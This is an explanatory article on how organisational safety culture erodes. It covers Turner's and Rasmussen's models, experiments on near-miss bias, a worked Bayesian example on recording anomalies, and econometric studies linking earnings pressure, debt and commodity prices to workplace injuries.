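# How safety culture erodes after near-misses and under schedule pressure

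## Safety culture, near-misses and production pressure

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and accident investigators have since applied it to refineries, railways, offshore platforms and spacecraft. A safety culture can weaken without anyone intending it. Researchers have looked for this erosion mainly after events that almost became accidents and under deadline or budget pressure.

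In a hypothetical case, the high-level alarm on a fuel depot's storage tank fails during a night delivery. An operator on his round happens to notice that the tank is almost full and closes the valve by hand. The next morning, one manager takes the log as proof that the defences work, because the operator caught the fault when the alarm failed and no fuel escaped. A colleague thinks it proves that the defences nearly failed, because the tank would have overflowed if the operator had walked his round ten minutes later. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about how much of the good outcome was luck.

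The night at the depot was a near-miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. Near-miss bias, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory, is the tendency to see such an event as a success and therefore judge the hazard to be smaller. That judgment is also convenient if another delivery is due that evening. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, budgets, competitors or investors to deliver faster or more cheaply.

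### Origin of the term

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), popularised the term "safety culture". The group introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988, but left its meaning open to interpretation. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The group wanted each operator's safety policy to make clear that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. It expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

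In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book on organisational accidents, the University of Manchester psychologist James Reason complained that the definition, though worthy, specified an ideal without the means of reaching it. He preferred to start from practices, because managers can change what people do more easily than what they value. These practices were reporting errors, drawing a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, handing control to experts in an emergency, and learning from the results.

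Definitions of safety culture still differ. When the Australian offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, surveyed its industry in 2012 and 2013, 92% of the participating companies had a strategy for improving safety culture or planned one soon, but they shared no definition of it. NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2025) defines it in terms of the basic assumptions that most members of an organisation hold about preventing major accidents, and uses stop authority as an example. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or unit to halt work on safety grounds without the consent of those responsible for the schedule. Many companies tell all their staff that they may stop an unsafe job, and staff typically agree that they would. Yet NOPSEMA describes many emergencies in which nobody did, so a formal right to stop work is weak evidence that staff habitually use it.

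### Safety as a non-event

Safety is hard to see because, when things go well, nothing happens. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". People who see nothing happening presume that nothing will happen if they carry on as before, but preventing accidents takes constant work, such as tests, repairs and small corrections. A depot that drops a tenth of that work will probably look the same the next day, and its costs will be lower.

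The problem is worst in industries with many layers of protection. Reason distinguished individual accidents, in which the person who errs is often the one hurt, from organisational accidents, which have many causes at many levels and can devastate people who had no part in them. The distinction underlies the term process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases from a plant rather than individual injuries such as falls. A miner or a builder can see what might kill him, but a control-room operator sits far from the hazard, behind alarms, automatic shutdowns, barriers and procedures, and may go a whole career without seeing a serious accident.

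Reason pictured these protections as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move about. An accident can happen only when the holes line up. He argued that because the layers are diverse and spread across the organisation, only something equally widespread, most likely culture, can weaken them all at once. All organisations have gaps they do not know about, but he thought a poor culture was distinguished by how it treated known ones. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office. The group treasurer later said there was "always something else more pressing".

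Reason attributed most of the difference in risk between airlines to safety culture, since they fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. He granted that national and company resources also play a part but did not separate their effect from that of culture, so his attribution is an expert judgement and the size of culture's share remains open.

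His remedy for this invisibility was to collect reports of incidents and near-misses and to check defences regularly, which he saw as the only way for an organisation to stay wary when accidents are rare. Near-misses are therefore among the best evidence a safe-looking organisation gets about its risks, and it loses that evidence if it records them as successes.

### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied how organisations full of competent people miss dangers that look obvious afterwards. He worked from public inquiry reports, starting with three disasters, and published his answer in articles in 1976 and in the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). A retrospective on his work, *Barry Turner*, reproduces the main passages.

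Turner's sequence begins with an organisation in a normal state, where precautions fit the accepted beliefs about hazards. During the incubation period that follows, which can last for years, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Eventually a precipitating event combines with the accumulated ones and exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure. The disaster follows immediately, then rescue, and then a readjustment in which people revise their beliefs about the hazard. Turner thought the last error before a disaster was relatively unimportant, because so many problems had already built up for it to set off.

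Why do the warnings go unread? Turner found several reasons in the inquiry reports:

- People's beliefs are too rigid to admit the warning, or a lesser problem distracts them (he called this a decoy), or they dismiss a complaint because it comes from an outsider.
- The situation is complex and the relevant information gets lost among the rest, or strangers on the site add to the hazard.
- The regulations are unknown or out of date, so nobody registers a breach.
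- People are reluctant to fear the worst, and they play down a danger as it emerges.

The Aberfan disaster, one of Turner's cases, followed a warning that anyone could see. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) recounts how, on 21 October 1966, a tip of colliery waste 500 feet above the Welsh village began to slide towards the schools below. A slide in 1944 had left its mark on the same mountainside, but nobody had established its cause. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) quotes the official tribunal's view that no fresh tipping should have begun there without a complete survey, boreholes and proper drainage.

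Later writers restated the model in engineering terms. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, described the incubation of latent errors, meaning faults that lie dormant until something activates them, and related it to Chernobyl, Challenger and the Bhopal chemical disaster. Turner observed that such faults stay in place unless something exposes them. A near-miss can expose them years before a disaster, with little harm, but if people record it as a success, it becomes another missed warning.

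### Rasmussen's safety boundary

Turner's model deals with information, while Jens Rasmussen, a researcher of industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, studied work and why it drifts. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured everyday work as moving freely within a space bounded on three sides by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work.

Instructions never cover every detail, so people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Two pressures move these variations towards the safety boundary. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways of doing the job, which moves it away from overload. If the work crosses the safety boundary irreversibly, an accident may follow even if nobody was reckless.

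Nobody knows where the boundary of safe operation lies. In a plant with several layers of protection, a breach of one layer has no immediate visible effect, because the others hold. The boundary also shifts with what other people do. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to choices about the ship's stability, the loads on trucks, the number of passengers, the design of the berths and the sailing schedule. People in separate departments and companies had made these choices at different times, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how all the choices fit together. He argued that if an extra precaution had prevented the act that triggered such an accident, another ordinary variation in people's work would very likely have triggered it later.

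Rasmussen's model suggests that some familiar remedies are weak. If engineers widen the safety margin, people adapt and use it up. A safety campaign counters cost pressure only while someone keeps it going. Rasmussen put most hope in making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting people practise near it. In his model, a near-miss is a rare measurement of where that boundary is. The model has no numbers, and he supported the idea of drift with court reports on accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, so it explains drift better than it predicts it.

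The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalisation of deviance" to the process by which a departure from a safety standard, repeated without disaster, becomes the accepted standard. Each accepted departure then becomes the starting point for the next. She developed the idea from the record of damaged O-ring seals on the space shuttle. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 papers that apply the idea to high-risk industries. Production pressure and the absence of bad consequences recur in them as contributing factors. However, most of this literature is conceptual, and the number of papers doesn't show how common the process is.

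### Complacency, disbelief and haste

Three different attitudes could leave the alarm at the fuel depot broken, and after a fire they would be hard to tell apart.

Complacency means checking and doubting less than a known hazard warrants. A complacent manager knows that tanks can overflow and has procedures that require a monthly alarm test, but lets the tests lapse because the alarm has always worked. This complacency is visible as gaps in the test log.

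A manager may instead believe that a serious accident is implausible. The hazard study then omits an overflow fire, nobody rehearses for one, and the budget includes nothing to prevent one, even though staff may carry out every scheduled test conscientiously. The Soviet nuclear industry came close to institutionalising this belief. Reason quotes the engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years people in the industry did not notify each other of accidents at power stations, as though there had been none.

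Putting speed first is different because the manager accepts that the hazard is real. He has the repair order for the alarm on his desk but postpones the repair until after the delivery. One sign is a dated record of an unresolved safety item next to a decision to proceed. Another is a reversed burden of proof, where those who want to stop must prove danger instead of those who want to proceed having to prove safety. Sedlar and colleagues recount that engineers who had doubts on the eve of the Challenger launch faced this demand. Turner had noticed that powerful groups can decide which hazards an organisation recognises at all.

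Figures on past overflow fires may persuade a manager who thinks such fires are implausible, but they will do little to influence one who already believes the fires can happen and has a delivery to meet.

Of the three terms, complacency has drawn the most criticism. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, and Erik Hollnagel used the complacency that automation supposedly induces in operators as their main example in *Human factors and folk models*. They objected that the term substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that it can't be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Hindsight adds to the problem, because once a plant has burned down, any check that would have prevented the fire looks like one a careful person would have made. Dekker (2002) urged investigators to work out why people's actions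 made sense at the time, rather than judge them for not doing what now seems obvious.

The objection succeeds against much everyday use of the word "complacency". It is weaker against a definition that refers only to behaviour recorded before the outcome. The IAEA advisers had already argued that intangible attitudes produce tangible signs, and that assessors should use those signs to test the attitudes. A count of completed alarm tests, for example, is specific, and it can disprove a charge of complacency if it stays level. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study of a real case, which found that Space Shuttle anomaly reports declined over successive missions before each of the two losses.

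Such counts need careful interpretation, because reports also fall when engineers fix the faults, though the researchers who counted the shuttle anomalies thought normalisation was the more likely cause. Reports can also rise for poor reasons. In Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010), the editors observed that a climate of blame encourages frequent but often less meaningful responses to incidents. People can be complacent only about hazards they know about. According to a later assessment of Chernobyl, which the consultancy Aerossurance relays second-hand, nobody had told the operating organisation how vital a minimum reactivity margin was, or how hazardous the reactor became at low power. If so, its operators were not complacent about those particular dangers. Even when people are complacent, the term only describes a decline in checking, and investigators still have to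 find out why people checked less.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Most of what we know about how safety cultures erode comes from disaster investigations. Turner relied on these investigations but warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge they did not have. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces, argued that investigators examine only the systems that failed, and never those with the same characteristics that did not. Dekker makes a similar point when he writes that organisations reveal "messy interiors" whether or not they are heading for an accident. Any large plant has overdue repairs and ignored memos for an investigator to find after an explosion.

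In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues reviewed twelve events, including a refinery explosion, a rail crash and a shuttle loss. All twelve showed shortfalls in safety culture, and business conditions such as a very tight schedule or a major reorganisation played some part in each. But the team chose the events partly for the extent to which investigators had identified organisational and cultural deficiencies, so a result of twelve out of twelve was close to guaranteed.

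Cases like these can show how safety culture erodes, because investigators recover the memos, logs and waivers and can follow a decision from one meeting to the next. Finding out how often erosion ends in disaster requires a survey of sites that never had one. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 similar sites suffer a disaster, and that all 12 had a poor safety culture. If 900 of the 1,000 sites have an equally poor one, the chance of disaster at such a site is 1.3%, barely above the 1.2% average. If only 100 have one, the chance is 12%. The 12 investigation reports would read the same either way, because they cover only the sites that had disasters.

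## Experiments on how people judge a near-miss

Experimenters can change how a story ends and see whether people judge it differently, which investigators cannot do with a real disaster. They randomly give each participant one of several versions of the story. If the versions differ only in the ending, the ending is the most likely reason for any difference in the answers. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University brought this method to the study of near-misses, and they and their co-authors have since done much of the research, partly with NASA funding.

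### The spacecraft manager and the rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that near-miss bias is why organisations learn less from near-misses than from obvious failures. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a spacecraft mission manager whose decisions led to success, failure, or a lucky escape from failure, depending on the version.

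Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the manager whose mission failed. Both students and people who worked on space missions did this. Only chance separated the lucky manager from the failed one, so ratings based on the quality of their decisions should have been close. Dillon and Tinsley saw a lost opportunity for both the manager and the organisation to learn. A manager who gets a good review after a lucky escape has little reason to work differently next time.

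A second set of studies examined what people do once they know about a near-miss. Participants decided whether to drive a simulated rover or stop. They entered each day's operations on a screen and could press buttons to see more information and estimates of wheel damage. According to the electronic supplement to their paper, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data but left a paragraph about earlier near-misses out of the control group's materials. Participants who had read the paragraph were more likely to take the riskier option.

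To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley distinguished calculated risk from felt risk. Calculated risk is the probability implied by the data, such as a 5% chance of losing the rover, and felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems to the person deciding. Two people can agree on the 5% but differ in how much it alarms them. In the rover studies, people who knew of earlier near-misses felt less at risk, which accounted for their riskier choices.

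In *Close encounters*, a later article for a disaster-prevention website, Dillon wrote that near-misses change people's sense of the danger and its consequences more than their estimate of how likely it is. If so, a safety department that circulates accurate probabilities will have limited success with managers who have come through several scares unharmed, because they may accept the figure and still not feel a need to act.

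### Disasters that almost happened

Some near-misses frighten people into taking more care. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tries to explain when this happens. It covers only good outcomes that depended on chance, so it excludes last-minute heroic rescues and bad luck such as narrowly missing a flight, which people also call near-misses.

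In their experiments, people's response to a near-miss depended on how they interpreted it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazardous situation and took more risk, for example by doing nothing to protect themselves. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The researchers call these resilient and vulnerable near-misses, because the same event can suggest that a system is tough or that it is exposed.

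The pattern appeared in three settings: a household evacuation decision before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig with a dangerous storm approaching. In the oil rig scenario, the resilient reading was again associated with riskier decisions and the vulnerable reading with more precautions. The participants differed in how much they knew about such hazards, so the effect wasn't confined to novices.

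In an experiment about hurricanes that Dillon and Tinsley (2015) reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, some participants heard of an earlier near-miss that had done no harm, others heard of one with conspicuous bad consequences, and the rest heard of neither. Those who heard of the harmless near-miss were less likely to take protective measures than people in either of the other groups. Their general appetite for risk was the same as that of the other groups, but they felt more optimistic, and this optimism helped to explain their choices.

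Professional knowledge gives limited protection against misjudging a near-miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research by the same team on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation, in which both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions after a near-miss.

The wording of the fuel depot's log therefore influences how carefully the next shift works. The entry "Operator closed valve, no fuel lost" encourages the resilient reading, while "Tank within ten minutes of overflowing when operator happened to pass" describes the same night but encourages the vulnerable one. A frightening description can also produce more caution than a hazard deserves. The experiments establish whether a change in description makes people more or less cautious, but working out how cautious they should be requires a separate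 calculation.

### What a survived anomaly is worth

In a hypothetical example, a launch vehicle is either sturdy or fragile, and its engineer thinks it is probably sturdy. On each flight, the vehicle is lost, returns with an anomaly such as a scorched seal, or returns without one.

| | If sturdy | If fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's initial belief | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of loss per flight | 0.1% | 5% |
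| Chance of returning with an anomaly | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of returning clean | 98.9% | 55% |

Before the first flight, the chance of loss is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. The vehicle then flies, has an anomaly and returns.

Suppose the engineer records the flight as a plain success, meaning only that the vehicle came back. A sturdy vehicle comes back 99.9% of the time and a fragile one 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, multiplies the initial probability of each design by the chance that such a vehicle comes back. That gives 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899 for sturdy and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for fragile. Dividing 0.095 by the sum of the two gives a 9.6% probability that the vehicle is fragile, down from 10%. The risk of loss on the next flight falls from 0.59% to 0.57%.

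If she records the anomaly instead, the products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for sturdy and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for fragile. The chance that the vehicle is fragile rises to 82%, and the risk on the next flight to 4.1%. Both records are true, but omitting the anomaly makes the estimated risk seven times lower. An engineer who went further and wrote that the flight was clean would estimate the risk at 0.39%.

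The gap widens with repetition. After ten flights that all return with an anomaly, an engineer who records them as successes estimates the risk at 0.41%, while one who records the anomalies estimates it at 5.0%. The first engineer makes no arithmetic mistake but grows steadily more confident in a vehicle that is almost certainly fragile. Shuttle flights that returned with damaged O-ring seals had anomalies of this kind.

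The size of the jump depends on how much more often a fragile vehicle produces the anomaly than a sturdy one, which is 40 times in this example. If sturdy vehicles came back with scorched seals just as often, the scorching would not help identify which kind this one was, and the estimate would stay at 0.59%. Engineers who disagree about what an anomaly means can therefore make progress by asking how often a sound design would produce it. They can't learn that from the vehicle's safe return.

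A long run of safe returns is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. NASA flew the shuttle 24 times without a loss before it lost Challenger. If the true chance of loss is 1% per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79% (0.99^24). If it is 5% per flight, such a run still happens 29% of the time. Twenty-four flights without a loss therefore allow a loss rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 flights in a row without a loss. These figures assume that the risk is the same on every flight and that one flight does not affect another.

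### When a defence did work

People are sometimes right to feel safer after a near-miss. Suppose the depot also has an automatic shut-off behind the alarm, which nobody has yet seen operate in a real overfill. The manager thinks it equally likely that the shut-off is a good one, which fails 1% of the time, or a bad one, which fails 40% of the time, so he expects it to fail in 20.5% of emergencies. One night the alarm fails and the shut-off closes the valve. A good shut-off is more likely to do this than a bad one, so his belief that the shut-off is good should rise from 50% to 62%, and his estimate of the chance that it fails next time should drop from 20.5% to 15.7%.

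However, that night was also evidence that the alarm is less reliable than he thought. The tank overflows only if both devices fail, so he has to multiply their chances of failing. If he used to expect the alarm to fail on one delivery in 100 and now expects one in 50, the risk of an overflow rises from about 0.21% to 0.31% per delivery, even though the shut-off worked. The overflow risk falls only if he raises his estimate of the alarm's chance of failing by less than about 30%.

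The version where an operator happened to be passing is less reassuring, because only the timing of his round saved the tank.

This makes the rover studies harder to judge. Participants who heard that earlier missions had escaped failure might have inferred that the equipment was tougher than the failure data indicated. Lowering their estimate of the risk was reasonable if they took those data as approximate, but not if they took them as final. The finding about felt risk favours Dillon and Tinsley's interpretation, because it suggests that people felt safer rather than recalculating the risk. It doesn't completely rule out the more charitable interpretation, since a person who has sensibly lowered an estimate will also feel safer.

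### Paid experiments and replications

In most of these experiments, participants say what they would do in an imagined situation, so a bad choice does not lead to a real loss such as a destroyed spacecraft or a flooded home. The rover simulation specified payoffs for its student players, but their situation was still very different from that of a manager with a launch date. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) used real money and got a different result.

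Their 160 participants watched a wheel with 18 fields. If it stopped on the single black field, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of experimental money, each worth €0.80. A stop on a field next to the black one counted as a near-loss. Participants traded insurance against the loss for 18 rounds, and one randomly drawn round determined their pay. The odds were visible and never changed, so a near-loss carried no information and a purely rational person would have ignored it.

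Heinrich and colleagues found that people ignored a near-loss when they priced insurance on their own, under rules that rewarded them for stating their true valuation. When participants traded insurance in a market, they became more cautious after a near-loss. Buyers offered 0.26 units more and sellers asked for 0.14 more, though the sellers' increase was only weakly significant. The researchers think that near-losses made people less certain how others would bid. But the market results did not differ significantly from those of a version in which people priced insurance individually and then saw everyone's bids, so social influence may account for part of the change.

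This is limited evidence against the near-miss effect, because only 32 people priced insurance entirely in private, half of them as buyers. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a fall of about a fifth in the buyers' bids. The wheel also removed much of what makes a real near-miss dangerous to interpret. At a refinery or a launch site, nobody knows the odds, and people have to infer them from events. The researchers also suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that participants might have read a stop beside the black field as a loss that almost happened, in which case Tinsley's team would have predicted more caution.

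Another wheel experiment suggests that small details determine how people interpret a near-miss. As Heinrich and colleagues recount, Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017) found in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* that people bet more cautiously when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautiously when it stopped just after, although the distance from the loss was the same. Perhaps stopping short makes the loss seem imminent, while passing it makes people feel they have got through. Most of the near-losses in the insurance experiment happened to be the kind that encourages caution.

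Evidence from real hazards is also mixed. Heinrich and colleagues cite 1978 field data suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their flood insurance lapse. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that looked for a "cry wolf" effect across two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after many people had evacuated, but Dow and Cutter found that the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions when Fran approached later that season. However, their result concerns people who took precautions that proved unnecessary, whereas the near-miss effect is mainly about people who took none and were lucky.

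Other researchers have found similar results with imagined scenarios, including one about cyber-attacks. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributed the risky choices to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something generally happens and too much to the case at hand. In four studies, he tested whether thinking concretely increases this neglect and thinking abstractly reduces it.

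That idea rests on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them in time, space or other respects. The multi-laboratory project *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* has since repeated four tests of the theory and found almost none of the predicted effect. For distance in time, the groups differed by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. For distance in space, the figures were 0.04 and 0.55. The laboratories did not test near-misses, so Kirshner's results could hold even if the theory is wrong. But a manager would be unwise to rely on mental distance to correct near-miss bias.

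### US airlines and NASA's unmanned missions

Airlines provide a test outside the laboratory, with professionals, real aircraft and serious consequences for mistakes. They also have elaborate systems for reporting incidents. By the time Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) wrote *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, the risk in US commercial aviation had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. With so few accidents to learn from, further improvement depends largely on learning from near-misses.

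The researchers analysed the records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical method in effect compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between careful and careless carriers would not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

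Newswise gives the example of an aircraft that rolls on the runway when it should be standing still, an overlooked kind of near-miss that had not yet caused an accident. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, said that airlines pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry, but that they might be missing the ones they consider benign. The researchers recommended that airlines report a wider range of events and look for the causes of small departures from normal.

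The airline result fits the laboratory distinction well. People easily see an obvious danger as a disaster that almost happened, but when a rolling aircraft hits nothing, they see only that no disaster occurred. Another possible explanation is that events that have never caused an accident are less dangerous on average, so correcting them would improve safety less. Researchers can't fully tell from the records whether an airline ignored a warning or had little to learn from it, and near-misses were not assigned to airlines at random.

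*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* looked at whether people at NASA report a near-miss at all, the step before learning from it. Dillon led the team, which included Madsen and Edward Rogers, the chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They examined anomaly reports from unmanned missions. The reports covered 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

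People reported more near-misses when NASA's safety climate was stronger, meaning that its leaders put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency. They also reported more when a project's stakes were higher. Each factor had its own effect, and the two interacted. A rise in reports is ambiguous by itself, because there may have been more anomalies to report, and engineers probably watch an important spacecraft more closely. The team therefore ran laboratory experiments, which confirmed that safety climate and project stakes each made people better at telling a near-miss from a success.

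Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, reported three related studies in which messages from the organisation made MBA students and NASA managers more critical of near-misses. This suggests that leaders can reduce near-miss bias, but also that they can make it worse. Madsen told BYU News that employees are very good at noticing what their managers really value, so managers have to back up talk about safety with action. If leaders start to stress cost or schedule instead, the number of reported near-misses can fall without any change in the hardware.

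## How deadlines and financial targets affect safety across firms

Economists have compared injury records from thousands of US workplaces, mostly ordinary factories, shops and mines, to find out whether production pressure also harms safety at firms that never have a disaster. Nobody records production pressure directly, so they use proxies such as a profit forecast that a firm only just meets, heavy debt, or a high price for the metal a mine produces.

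### Firms that just meet a profit forecast

Stock-market analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when its earnings for the fourth quarter of 2004 were one cent below the forecast. Managers who expect to fall slightly short can cut spending or get more work out of their staff before the period ends.

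Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether more workers get hurt when companies try to meet earnings forecasts. They matched the earnings of 868 companies with injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected from individual sites between 2002 and 2011. The sample had 35,350 observations, each covering one site in one year. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 had an injury at firms that met or just beat the forecast, against one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, a difference of about 12%. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

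The best argument that pressure caused this result is that the injury rate was highest among firms near their forecasts, where a little extra effort or a small cut can decide whether they meet the target. If injuries simply rose when firms struggled, the rate should have been highest among those that missed their forecasts, and if injuries rose when firms thrived, it should have been highest among those that beat them comfortably. Among firms near their targets, injuries were also higher where each employee produced more and where discretionary spending fell, which could include spending on training and supervision.

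The link was weaker in highly unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people hurt at work. It was also weaker at firms with many government contracts, since governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. Caskey and Ozel think managers find it harder to overlook safety when injuries clearly cost the firm money.

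However, firms did not end up near their forecasts at random. Some got there by pushing their staff and others had an ordinary year, and the earnings figures don't distinguish the two groups. A surge of orders late in the year could also have brought a firm up to its forecast and led to more injuries without any pressure from investors. Misreporting is less of a concern, because managers who manipulate their earnings might well discourage injury reports too, which would make the true difference larger than the recorded one.

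Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially firms with weak internal governance. The two findings are compatible, because coverage by more analysts could make a firm safer in general even if a forecast just within reach makes it less safe for a while.

### Debt and shortages of cash

Spending on safety pays off slowly, so a firm short of cash may cut it even when it would be worthwhile. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) looked for this effect in 43,721 yearly records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms, excluding banks and regulated utilities.

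Researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between firms), its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that the cost of the injuries had caused the borrowing.

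The debt result could have other explanations. Bad management may cause a firm both to lose money and to injure people, and a fast-growing firm may borrow heavily while hiring inexperienced staff. Cohn and Wardlaw warned against reading the result as strong evidence of cause and effect. They therefore looked for occasions when a firm's cash changed for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

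| Source of the change in cash | Change in injury rate for one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits brought home | 8.7% fall after a gain | Not significant in one of two models when the comparison stays within industries |
| Debt that fell due when credit dried up in 2008 | 11.9% rise after a loss | Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis |
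| Oil prices, for the non-oil sites of oil companies | 8.4% fall after a gain | Only 150 affected workplaces, in 19 firms |

The percentages look large partly because the researchers scaled them to a one-standard-deviation change in cash. The tax holiday gave firms much less extra cash than that, and the measured fall in injuries was about 2.4% of the average rate. But any rival explanation has to account for all three results. Poor management, for example, might explain the crisis result, but not why a non-oil factory became safer when the oil price rose.

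Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts usually include covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set level. If a firm breaches one, the lender gains a say in how the firm is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses among rank-and-file employees increased after such breaches, and attributes the increase to the cost-cutting that creditors impose.

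### Mines when prices are high

If a lack of cash were the only problem, workplaces would be safest in good times, but national statistics show more injuries in booms. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain how both patterns can occur. A high metal price gives a mine money for safer equipment, but it also makes every hour spent on training or maintenance more expensive in lost output. Their formula for the net effect on accidents is, in slightly simplified notation:

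dA/dp = A_q · dq/dp + A_T · dT/dp + A_E · dE/dp

In the researchers' model, when a commodity's price rises, mines produce more and provide less safety training, and both changes add accidents. Mines also improve their safety equipment, which prevents some accidents. The model doesn't determine whether accidents rise or fall overall, so the researchers used quarterly data on US metal mines and the prices of 16 commodities from 1983 to 2015.

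Prices make a good test because no single US mine is large enough to move the world price of gold or copper, so neither a mine's managers nor its accidents can have caused the price change. Charles and colleagues found that a 1% rise in price led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter, so a 20% rise would mean roughly 3% more. Future prices had no relation to current injuries, as one would expect if the result is genuine. Inspectors on routine visits also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price.

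In Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*, Yale economist Kerwin Kofi Charles described a mine owner's thinking: "That safety training? Let's put it off."

A change in reporting could have produced the same figures. Miners may be less willing to report an injury when prices are low and they fear for their jobs than when the mine is busy. The researchers therefore checked injuries that are harder to hide, and these rose too. They included traumatic injuries, such as those from a sudden blow, and injuries that killed or disabled someone or kept them off work. High prices also bring in new workers, who get hurt more often. Injuries rose most among miners with less than six months at the mine, but also rose among those who had been there longer.

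The researchers isolated the effect of cash by studying companies that own mines producing different metals. When the price of silver rises, a gold mine under the same owner may receive some of the cash, but its own output is worth no more. A 1% rise in the prices of sister mines' metals reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. In the same group of mines, a 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased injuries by about 0.12%. Extra cash therefore made mines safer, as Cohn and Wardlaw had found, but the incentive to produce more had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

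### Higher wages and faster work

A rise in the minimum wage puts a different kind of cost pressure on firms. Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026) reports that injuries among low-wage workers rose by about 4% when the minimum wage rose by 10%. The finding comes from a study by Michael Davies, R. Jisung Park and Anna Stansbury of more than 13 million workers' compensation claims in California between 2000 and 2019. They could make many comparisons because state and city minimum wages rose at different times and affected some occupations more than others.

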